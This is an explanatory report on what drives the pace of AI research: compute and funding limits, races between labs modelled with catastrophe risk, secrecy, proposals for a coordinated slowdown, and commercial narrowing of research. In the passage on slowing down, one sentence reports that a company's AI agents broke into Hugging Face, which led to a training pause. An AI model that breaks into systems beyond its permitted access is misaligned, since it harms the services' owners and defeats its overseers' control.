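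AI systems may relieve a shortage of labour, and they could in principle allow research input to grow without more money. Better models do more research, which produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for progress to speed up with no growth in staff or compute, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the recent figure at about 9%, based on a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported while its models improved by 16 points.

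The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, but the effect is also growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. In one test, however, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, while spending on human labour kept producing results for longer. For now the industry probably needs growing budgets to maintain its pace, but this could change within a few years.

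### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The formula treats better methods and more compute as separate contributions that multiply. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest gains come from methods whose advantage grows with compute makes this doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues show what could go wrong with an extreme example:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the methods, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose A is 8 and T is 4. Capability is then 4 × 4 = 16. Doubling A to 16 leaves capability at 16, because there is too little compute to make use of the better methods. Doubling T to 8 instead raises capability to 64.

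In such a world, an industry that stopped adding compute would soon stop making better models, however good its researchers were. Real methods depend less on added compute, but a freeze in compute would still slow progress more than the first formula implies.

Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. These researchers had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute, though Cunningham and colleagues point out that academic laboratories already do this to some extent. A long freeze in compute growth would give everyone a reason to look for such methods. Progress would probably slow at first and then recover somewhat as researchers changed direction, but there is no good evidence on how large the recovery would be.

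### How long the inputs can keep growing

The leading companies' compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

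After that, the labs can grow only as fast as chip production. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, even allowing for better chips. Starting from Epoch AI's suggested figure of about $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of what the American economy now produces in a year. It is hard to see who could pay this unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

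If spending stopped rising, compute would keep growing, though gradually more slowly, because companies would still be adding chips to those they already had. By the end of 2025 they had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, about 13 million of them that year. If they had spent as much in 2026 and in 2027 as in 2025, and each dollar had bought 30% more computing power every year, their total computing power would have grown about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second.

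Local opposition can also block construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much such a slowdown might delay AI progress. They assumed that compute is the only research input that matters, and that a model's time horizon (METR's measure of the length of task it completes half the time) depends on its effective compute. Under these assumptions, slower compute growth slows both the growth of training runs and the search for better methods, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

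As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each maker had used nearly the same methods for every size. The time horizon rose with compute along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, as the theory requires, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. They acknowledge that two families are not much evidence.

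They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows quickly until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those forecasts, models would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay grows from four years to seven if models must succeed on 80% of tasks instead of half, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

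The forecast's dates already look too late. The best model had a horizon of about 17 hours in April 2026, and a working month is only ten times as long, so at the current pace models would reach a one-month horizon in 2027. Progress since the forecast has been faster than the seven-month doubling time it was based on. The dates may hold up less well than the general lesson that a slowdown in compute delays goals almost within reach only a little, but delays distant ones a great deal.

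### What a funding collapse would do

Investors might lose patience before the industry reaches any physical limit. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* reports the investor Harris Kupperman's August 2025 estimate that the AI industry would need $160 billion of revenue a year for at least a decade to break even on that year's capital spending alone. That was more than ten times what the industry was then earning. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn at a rate of nearly $120 billion a year, so revenue has grown much faster than sceptics expected. But capital spending has roughly doubled since the estimate, so by the same reasoning the revenue needed to break even has too.

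Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). An index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

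Researchers keep their chips when share prices fall, so a fall affects research only if it makes raising money harder. There is little sign of that yet. Anthropic completed its share sale in the same November, and the hyperscalers still expect capital spending to rise in their latest forecasts.

A reader of Todd's newsletter argued that a real collapse in funding would slow AI much more than most technologies, because AI progress depends on investment that keeps multiplying. Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a shortage of money would hardly have slowed the iPhone. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but thought a stock market crash might not cause one, because the hyperscalers' other businesses hold up well in downturns. He added that this protection has weakened as companies borrow more and spend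 a larger share of their revenue on data centres.

He also argued that past investment has already paid for much of the compute that will arrive over the next couple of years. If companies cut spending now, researchers might not notice until about 2028, and by then better models might have attracted new money. The reader changed his mind after hearing this. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which suggests a similar delay, although a company that runs out of money may never receive what it ordered.

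The research formula gives a rough estimate of what would happen once the delay is over. Effective compute is the quality of methods multiplied by training compute, so their growth rates add up. When methods grow at a rate of 1.1 and compute at 1.3, effective compute grows 11-fold a year. If compute and research input then both grew at only 0.1, and β is 1, effective compute would be growing 1.9-fold a year after the first year and 1.5-fold a year after the third. AI would keep improving, but much more slowly than people are used to.

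A short slump would do less harm. If research input grew at a rate of 0.1 per year for two years and then returned to 1.15, the field would end up a little under two years behind where it would have been, and would eventually improve as fast as before. The danger is that growth might never recover, because the old rate was too high to last anyway.

How bad a collapse would be also depends on how much of the research funding comes from customers. Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its compute bill, so without new investors it could probably keep most of its present chips running, but it could not quadruple them every year. OpenAI, which loses far more, might have to cut back. Today's revenue could therefore support a large AI industry through a slump, unlike the revenue of expert-system companies in the 1980s, but the industry needs investors and lenders to keep growing at its recent rate.

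### Whether a crowded field advances smoothly

The discussion so far has treated progress as steady. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, has argued that a large, well-funded field should advance smoothly. He debated this at length in late 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superhuman AI could appear suddenly and be fatal.

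Christiano observed that valuable technology usually takes a lot of work to make, and that the more valuable it is, the more people are already working on it. The Wright brothers could get far ahead of everyone else because the first aeroplanes were worth so little that few people were trying to build them. By the time aircraft were valuable, an industry had grown up around them and improvements came in many small steps. In a crowded field, somebody has usually taken the easy gains already, so a small group with one clever idea rarely overtakes everyone.

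Programs that play the board game Go improved slowly for decades until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Christiano's best guess was that DeepMind's programs ended up about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. Although this seemed to be a counterexample, he thought it was what one should expect when a rich company enters a field in which hardly anyone had invested.

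Yudkowsky agreed that making something valuable often takes a lot of work but doubted that money could make progress smooth. He thought the core group of researchers on a problem often works poorly with more than about 50 people, so a field with many researchers could still miss an important idea. Financial markets have far more participants than AI research, yet their prices still sometimes fail to reflect events that some people saw coming.

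He also argued that steady improvement in a technology can have sudden effects. A nuclear reactor just short of the critical point produces very little power, but a slightly larger one sustains a chain reaction. Human brains are structured much like chimpanzee brains, but only humans have built reactors. If general intelligence has a similar threshold, a gradual rise in test scores would give little warning that it was about to be crossed.

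Yudkowsky and Christiano could not agree even on how to interpret EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play, perhaps a quarter of what the best comparable program needed. Yudkowsky thought the result contradicted Christiano's view. Christiano replied that few people had worked on learning from so little play, and that a fourfold gain was not unusual for such a small area. His answer is fair, but it shows a weakness in his argument. Whether a field counts as crowded depends on where one draws its boundaries, and it is easy to draw them after seeing a result.

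The evidence since then is mixed, but on the whole it favours Christiano. Yudkowsky did better on mathematics, where he had given higher odds than Christiano that AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But in 2021 he also compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles only 99% of situations and is therefore almost worthless. Its successors still make mistakes, yet they bring in more than $100 billion a year. The best public scores on the capabilities index have also stayed close to a straight line since reasoning models appeared. Those models were themselves a jump, but they came from a method on which companies had previously used little compute, much as Christiano would expect.

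The transformer's history partly supports both sides. A few people at Google invented it with cheap experiments, and spending more on the older designs would not have worked as well. But companies then spent five years and billions of dollars making transformers larger before most people had heard of them.

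## Competition between companies: speed, duplicated work and secrecy

Several companies employ the researchers and own the chips that drive AI progress, and competition between these companies could speed up AI research or slow it down. Each has a reason to hurry, because the first to build a better model can expect the most customers. But they also hide many of their results from one another, repeat one another's experiments, and cut work short to meet release dates.

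### Patent races

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s as a "patent race". Two or more firms want the same invention, and each decides how much to spend on finding it. The economics site IPdigIT (2014) explains that the first to succeed gets a patent and a dominant position in the market. In Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979), one of the founding papers, a firm that spends more has a better chance of succeeding in any given year but can still lose through bad luck.

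Loury proved that, under a mild condition, each firm spends less when it has more rivals, but the invention still arrives sooner. As a hypothetical example, suppose a single firm spends enough to succeed at a rate of 0.5 times a year, so it needs two years on average. If four firms compete and each spends less, for a rate of 0.3, their combined rate is 1.2 and the first success comes after ten months on average.

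In Loury's model, the same four firms would spend less and wait longer for the patent if they had one owner. When they compete, each firm spends extra partly to win a patent that a rival would otherwise have won. This adds nothing to the firms' combined gains, because one of them gets the patent either way. Competing firms therefore move faster than coordinated ones would, and they waste money doing it.

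This result depends on the winner taking everything. If losers can copy the invention cheaply, being first is worth less, and firms may spend too little on research instead of too much. AI has no single patent to win and companies copy each other quickly, so the theory of patent races applies to it only loosely.

### A race in which everyone shares the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition with the added risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every competitor. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

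Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its compute for research on stronger models. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Every lab's compute doubles every six months. At a given level of capability, a lab that quadruples its research compute progresses twice as fast.

If no catastrophe happens, every lab keeps a business of a certain value, and one lab also wins a prize, which stands for commercial leadership. Gan makes the prize worth three times one lab's business, or half of what the whole industry is worth. Arriving early improves a lab's odds without settling the matter. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. Each lab tries to maximise

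payoff = chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (prize × chance of winning it + value of business)

Delay can make the industry safer by giving safety research more time before each stronger model arrives. Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce risk before a lab accepts it, measuring risk as cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger month by month. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means about an 11% probability of catastrophe.

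If the three labs decide together, a month's delay reduces the prize's value to them by only 0.25%, the discount for waiting, because one of them will win it whatever the pace. They should therefore accept a month's delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025.

A lab that decides alone also pays 0.25% for waiting, and it loses another 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize. Its delay also removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove. The benefit of a month's delay by everyone therefore has to be three times 2.75%, or about 0.083, before one lab will wait. In general,

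required benefit = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds. With Gan's values this is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825, which is 33 times what the labs would require if they decided together. Competing labs therefore put far more compute into research.

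| Scenario | Compute for research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule cuts research more than 800-fold but makes the takeoff period less than four times as long, because the labs' compute keeps doubling.

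### What Gan proves and what he assumes

In Gan's model, competing labs choose to do more research than a common rule would set, provided that a month's delay is worth more when all labs are moving faster. This condition holds in Gan's main scenario but not in every version of the model.

The numbers are mostly assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the size of the prize. More importantly, he set the research share at 50% and then picked the value of κ that makes racing labs choose it. The model therefore calculates what the same labs would do under other rules, and does not predict that competing labs would put half their compute into research. Its results depend heavily on the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed. If that probability is 25%, a racing lab requires about 7 times the benefit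 that a common rule does, instead of 33 times.

The model also has limited relevance to ordinary research, because its labs slow down only for safety. If nobody learned anything about safety from a delay, the labs would go at full speed even under the common rule, because Gan leaves out the money they earn from customers along the way. He gives a reason why rivals might ignore a danger they all recognise, but he doesn't show that rivalry speeds up harmless research.

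Gan also proves that open source would remove the effect of racing, but only if every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, so that all of them worked from one shared frontier. No lab could then get ahead, so speed would not help it win the prize. A lab's research would also change everyone's arrival date and everyone's danger by the same proportion, so the lab would weigh the two as a coordinated body would. Gan acknowledges that real releases do not meet this condition, because companies publish late, keep some research private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

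He also assumes that the shared frontier advances with the labs' average research effort rather than their total. Under this assumption, three labs that pool everything they know progress no faster than one lab alone. In reality, they could stop repeating one another's experiments, so openness might speed up research even if it also removed a reason to hurry.

In other models, competition need not lead to a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond a safety level that rises steadily. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, and a firm that is ahead may stop and wait. In between, either can happen. Restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while,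 because a firm that speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines what happens when a fixed amount of resources is divided among more or fewer firms. In its model, having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so development is faster even though the total is unchanged. None of these models measures what real companies do, but in all of them a prize for arriving first can make rivals go faster than they would if they worked together.

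### Repeated experiments

When a lab finds that an idea does not work, it rarely tells anyone, so its competitors may pay to test the same idea. Suppose three labs each run 150 experiments, of which 100 are the same at every lab and 50 are unique to that lab. Together they pay for 450 experiments and get 250 different results. Labs use most of their research compute on work before the final training run, so a large share of it could go to repeated experiments. Nobody outside the labs can measure this repetition, because the failures are not published.

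Jones's research formula, in which duplicated effort lowers the exponent λ, gives a rough upper limit on how much progress duplication loses. If three equally large labs shared nothing and completely duplicated one another's work, merging them would in effect triple their research input. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimated, that would put them just under a year ahead. Real labs learn a lot from one another, so the actual loss is probably much smaller. A merged lab might also raise less money, since the fear of falling behind is one reason companies spend so much.

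Some repetition is also useful. A second team may catch a mistake in the first team's test, or persist with an idea that its inventor neglected. Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI was quicker to turn large transformers into a popular product. If one organisation had controlled all AI research, its managers' bad decisions would have slowed the whole field.

### Chips for customers

A chip cannot be used for an experiment while it is being used to serve a customer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. If supply and demand started out equal, demand would be about three times supply a year later. The estimate is informal, and supply and demand are hard to compare.

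An AI company with rivals is under pressure to give customers chips that its researchers could use, because customers who have to wait might leave for good. The effect of this pressure has varied: the share of compute going to research fell at OpenAI in 2025 but rose at Anthropic. Customers also pay for the next chips, so research may later gain more compute than it gives up now.

### Why GPT-5 was a smaller training run

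Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained each new generation of GPT with roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a new method and a shortage of time.

The new method, used to train reasoning models, made post-training much more effective. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI spent about $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new method, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could produce an equally good model.

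OpenAI could have applied the method to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and probably got an even better result. But it would first have needed more good practice problems and many more experiments, which take longer on a large model. It was also under pressure to release something, because Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI believes OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

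If this explanation is right, competition cut short a training run but not the research around it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute would nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. The deadline gave customers a state-of-the-art model sooner, but it delayed learning how the method works on very large models. Epoch AI inferred this explanation from outside OpenAI, which may also have wanted a smaller model because it is cheaper to run.

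### What companies no longer publish

Secrecy protects a company's lead and slows everyone else's research. In 2017 Google described the transformer in enough detail for anyone to build one. In March 2023 OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing the "competitive landscape" as well as safety. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models.

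The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies revealed least about training data, training compute and how people use the models. The fall may overstate the decline in transparency, because the 2025 edition used some new criteria and added new companies.

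Companies have also tightened their rules on research papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that it considered strategic. A six-month delay is long for a competitor that could have used the result, but it does much less harm than never publishing. Anthropic similarly withheld most of METR's evidence about Anthropic's faster progress, saying it would help others go faster too. If Anthropic is right, its secrecy is slowing the rest of the field.

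A company's secrets are worth more if more of its models' quality comes from them. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's training compute, release date and developer to explain its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They defined a company's "secret sauce" as the amount by which its models consistently outscored others with the same release date and training compute.

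The study found large differences in how efficiently developers used compute. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used its compute 60 times as efficiently as they did. Methods that spread through the whole field made compute 7.5 times as effective over the period. But the compute behind the best-scoring models grew about 5,000-fold, far more than any of these advantages. Compute accounted for 77% of the top model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end.

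Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead for long without better access to compute. Secrecy therefore probably does less harm to a rich competitor, which can reach a similar result with its own chips, than to a university, which needs efficient methods most. However, the estimates mostly predate reasoning models. They also count only the compute used to train each model, so a small model trained on a larger one's answers looks more efficient than it was. This may explain part of Microsoft's advantage, since it specialised in small models trained partly on such answers.

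### How findings get out

Researchers who change employers carry knowledge with them, even if they publish less afterwards. A company can forbid them to take documents, but they still remember which experiments failed. Jacob Coxon, for example, had worked on pre-training at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of racing.

Open-weight models spread results more widely because outsiders can study them and train them further, though their makers may keep the data and training code private. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January, slightly more than in October 2025, when it last measured the gap. The gap averaged 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian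 Raschka, 2026) put the lag at about three months on 3 December. The lag is longer for some skills, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October.

A short lag could have causes other than the leaders' methods leaking within a few months. The makers of open models may have found the methods themselves, or read them in papers. They can also use distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers, to copy its abilities without knowing how its developer produced them. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", as the blogger Willison notes, while saying it has never advocated a ban on open weights.

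Copying speeds up progress by letting more groups work with nearly the best models, but slows it by reducing what a company can earn by being first, and so how much it can afford to spend. Investors have kept funding frontier models that others match within months, which suggests that a lead of a few months is still valuable, or at least that investors think so.

### The dispute over slowing down together

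In 2026 the companies began to say that competition was pushing them too fast. Anthropic said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve much less than a joint pause (quoted in Dawn). Lawfare reports that Anthropic expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI published a report arguing that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone".

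In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop tools that could slow automated AI development if necessary. The letter describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

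In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for a slowdown. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, but said that limits on speed would need industry-wide coordination and government support. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, backed him in general terms. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis suggests that withholding capabilities could make matters worse, because it makes restraint harder to keep up. State lawmakers, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), urged the labs to agree on a common framework immediately.

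Each company can slow its own work but not the others', as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026). For example, Altman said OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Restraint by one company might also reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, when one lab adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Gan also shows that rivals can respond to small acts of restraint by speeding up if the prize is small enough. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. They find that competitors should slow down too if one firm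 can convincingly commit to more caution, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

Critics replied that a common slowdown would benefit the companies already in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" meant to slow its rivals, which the company denies (Fortune, 2026). According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run Global Times saw an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies".

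Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, as its critics say, but that does not make its argument wrong. If all the companies would prefer a slower race, even a selfish one would want rules that bind everyone. Whether such rules protect incumbents depends on what they require. If every company must slow down in proportion, the leader keeps its lead and spends less to defend it. If the limit applies only to the most capable models, companies further behind can catch up. Audits and resident evaluators mainly burden small companies, unless the law exempts those companies. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and on distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Both would protect the leading American companies, whatever happened to the overall pace.

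No agreement on speed has followed. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. A private agreement among competitors to slow down might break competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants the government involved.

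In November Amodei proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, while still opposing a general pause. His company's strategy is to lead the industry so that others copy its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he acknowledged a cost of this strategy, which is that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He had little to gain from admitting this, so it is better evidence that competition speeds up AI than the companies' complaints about one another.

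## How commerce shapes which problems are pursued

Competition affects what companies work on as well as how fast they work. A company that needs a better model before its rivals has reason to prefer problems it can solve soon, with solutions it can sell quickly and keep to itself. Economists have long expected commercial research to neglect some problems for similar reasons.

### Findings a company cannot keep

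Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) explains why companies do too little basic research. The company pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to others, which economists call a knowledge spillover. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and the result is worth $30 million to the world, of which the company can collect $6 million. The company will turn it down, although the world would have gained $20 million. Nelson expected companies with many products to do more basic research than others, because they are more likely to have a use for whatever they find. Google, for example, whose researchers invented the transformer, could use better language processing in search, translation and advertising.

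Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a finding is hard to sell because buyers can't judge its value until they know what it is, and by then they have no need to pay for it.

AI companies have partly escaped these problems. ChatGPT's users never see how OpenAI made the model, so OpenAI can earn money from a general finding without selling or revealing it. Nelson's reasoning therefore suggests that AI companies will pay for more basic research than most companies do, but publish less of it as the market grows. That is roughly what has happened. They are still likely to neglect work that they can't profit from even by keeping it secret, such as tools for people who can't afford them.

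### Wages and freedom

In *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (2008), Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein examined when an idea should pass from scientists who choose their own work to a company that directs its scientists.

In their model, a product needs several steps of research, each building on the last, and nobody earns anything until the final step succeeds. One scientist works on each step. She may like the line of research that leads to the product, or she may prefer another. A university lets her choose. A company can insist on the useful line, but it has to pay her more, because she may have to give up work she would rather do. In slightly simplified notation,

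value of the step at a university = α × p × V − R

value of the step at a company = p × V − R − (1 − α) × z

Here V is the value of success at this step, p is the chance that work on the useful line succeeds, and α is the chance that the scientist prefers that line. R is the normal salary, and z is the extra pay that would compensate her for working on a line she dislikes. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the company does better whenever p × V is greater than z. α doesn't affect the choice, because a company's control helps, and makes her do work she dislikes, only when she would have preferred another line.

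Suppose the normal salary is $50,000, z is $200,000, and both probabilities are one half. If the product is worth $1 million, the last step is worth $350,000 at a company and $200,000 at a university, so a company should do it. Success at the step before is worth only that $350,000, so that step is worth $25,000 at a company and $37,500 at a university. In this model, early research belongs in universities because it is worth too little to justify paying scientists to give up their freedom.

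If the product is worth $1.2 million instead, the earlier step is worth $75,000 at a company and $62,500 at a university, so the company should do both steps. A growing market therefore moves research into companies at an earlier stage, much as happened in AI after 2012. Companies' chips have the same effect if they make success more likely.

This basic version of the model assumes the scientist's preferred line of research has no value. If that research is worth D on average, the company should take over only when p × V is greater than z + D. Nobody knows D in advance. In 1985, for example, neural networks would have looked like a detour from expert systems. A company also has little reason to count D, since others may get the benefit. Companies may therefore take over too early from society's point of view.

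However, the pay gap between companies and universities does not measure how much pay researchers give up for freedom. Hinton kept the right to publish when he joined Google, and much of today's highest pay comes from companies bidding against each other for the same few people. Academics are also less free than the model assumes, because they have to win grants.

### Whether AI research has narrowed

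The best-known study of the question is *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020) by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos. They used software to sort AI papers from an open online archive into topics, according to which words tend to occur together. They then measured diversity in three ways, because a field can be diverse in more than one sense:

- Balance is high when no few topics take most of the papers. One can measure it by the chance that two papers picked at random are on different topics.
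- The Rao-Stirling index also considers how different the topics are. It is the average distance in subject between two papers picked at random, so a field split between vision and ethics scores higher than one split between two kinds of image recognition.
- Weitzman's measure adds up how much distinct ground the topics cover, whatever their size. It falls when a topic disappears, but not when it merely shrinks.

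Klinger and his co-authors found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in the years before 2020, and that research involving companies was less diverse than academic research. Company researchers concentrated on neural networks that need a lot of data and compute, and did less work on other methods, health applications and the social effects of AI. Some large, prestigious universities also covered fewer topics than their size would suggest, so a narrow focus was not limited to companies.

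In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. They measured inequality between topics with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if every topic has the same share and close to one if a single topic has nearly everything. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose. The Gini coefficient does not account for how different the topics are, and the study does not separate companies from universities.

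The narrowing of research would probably have begun without company money. The timing of the turn is evidence against commerce as the cause, because companies began bidding for Hinton's group only at the end of 2012. Academics also had good reason to move to a method that worked, whoever was paying them. Company money may have strengthened the trend later.

### Papers that companies pay for

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked for the influence of money more directly, using the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify funders. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The table gives their results for 2018 to 2022.

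| | Company funding | Public or charitable funding | No stated funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Share with "high impact" | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| Share of references to ten main fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |
| Average age of the work cited | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |

Median citations are better evidence than the "high impact" share that company-funded papers have more influence. The share is based on the h5-index, the largest number n for which n papers have at least n citations each. Gnewuch and Ruas divide this index by the number of papers, which favours small groups. If two identical groups merged, the number of papers would double but the index would rise by less, so the share would fall even though the papers were the same. The correlation that Gnewuch and Ruas report between funding and citations is also weak,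 at 0.133, and corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% they give. Companies may choose researchers who would have been cited anyway.

The paper's title also mentions "greater insularity" and a "larger recency bias", but both effects are small. Company-funded papers cite one another about two percentage points more than papers in general cite them. The equivalent gap is larger for publicly funded papers and for unfunded papers. The work cited by company-funded papers differs in age from the work cited by unfunded papers by less than three months. Even the small difference in fields may be partly an artefact, because the ten fields are those that company-funded papers cite most.

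Company researchers rarely credit their employer as a funder, so many of their papers probably fall into the group with no stated funding. The study is therefore better evidence about company-sponsored university research than about research inside companies. It gives little reason to think that sponsorship has narrowed the field.

### The AlphaFold team

Counts of papers also can't show why a company stops working on something. In late July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

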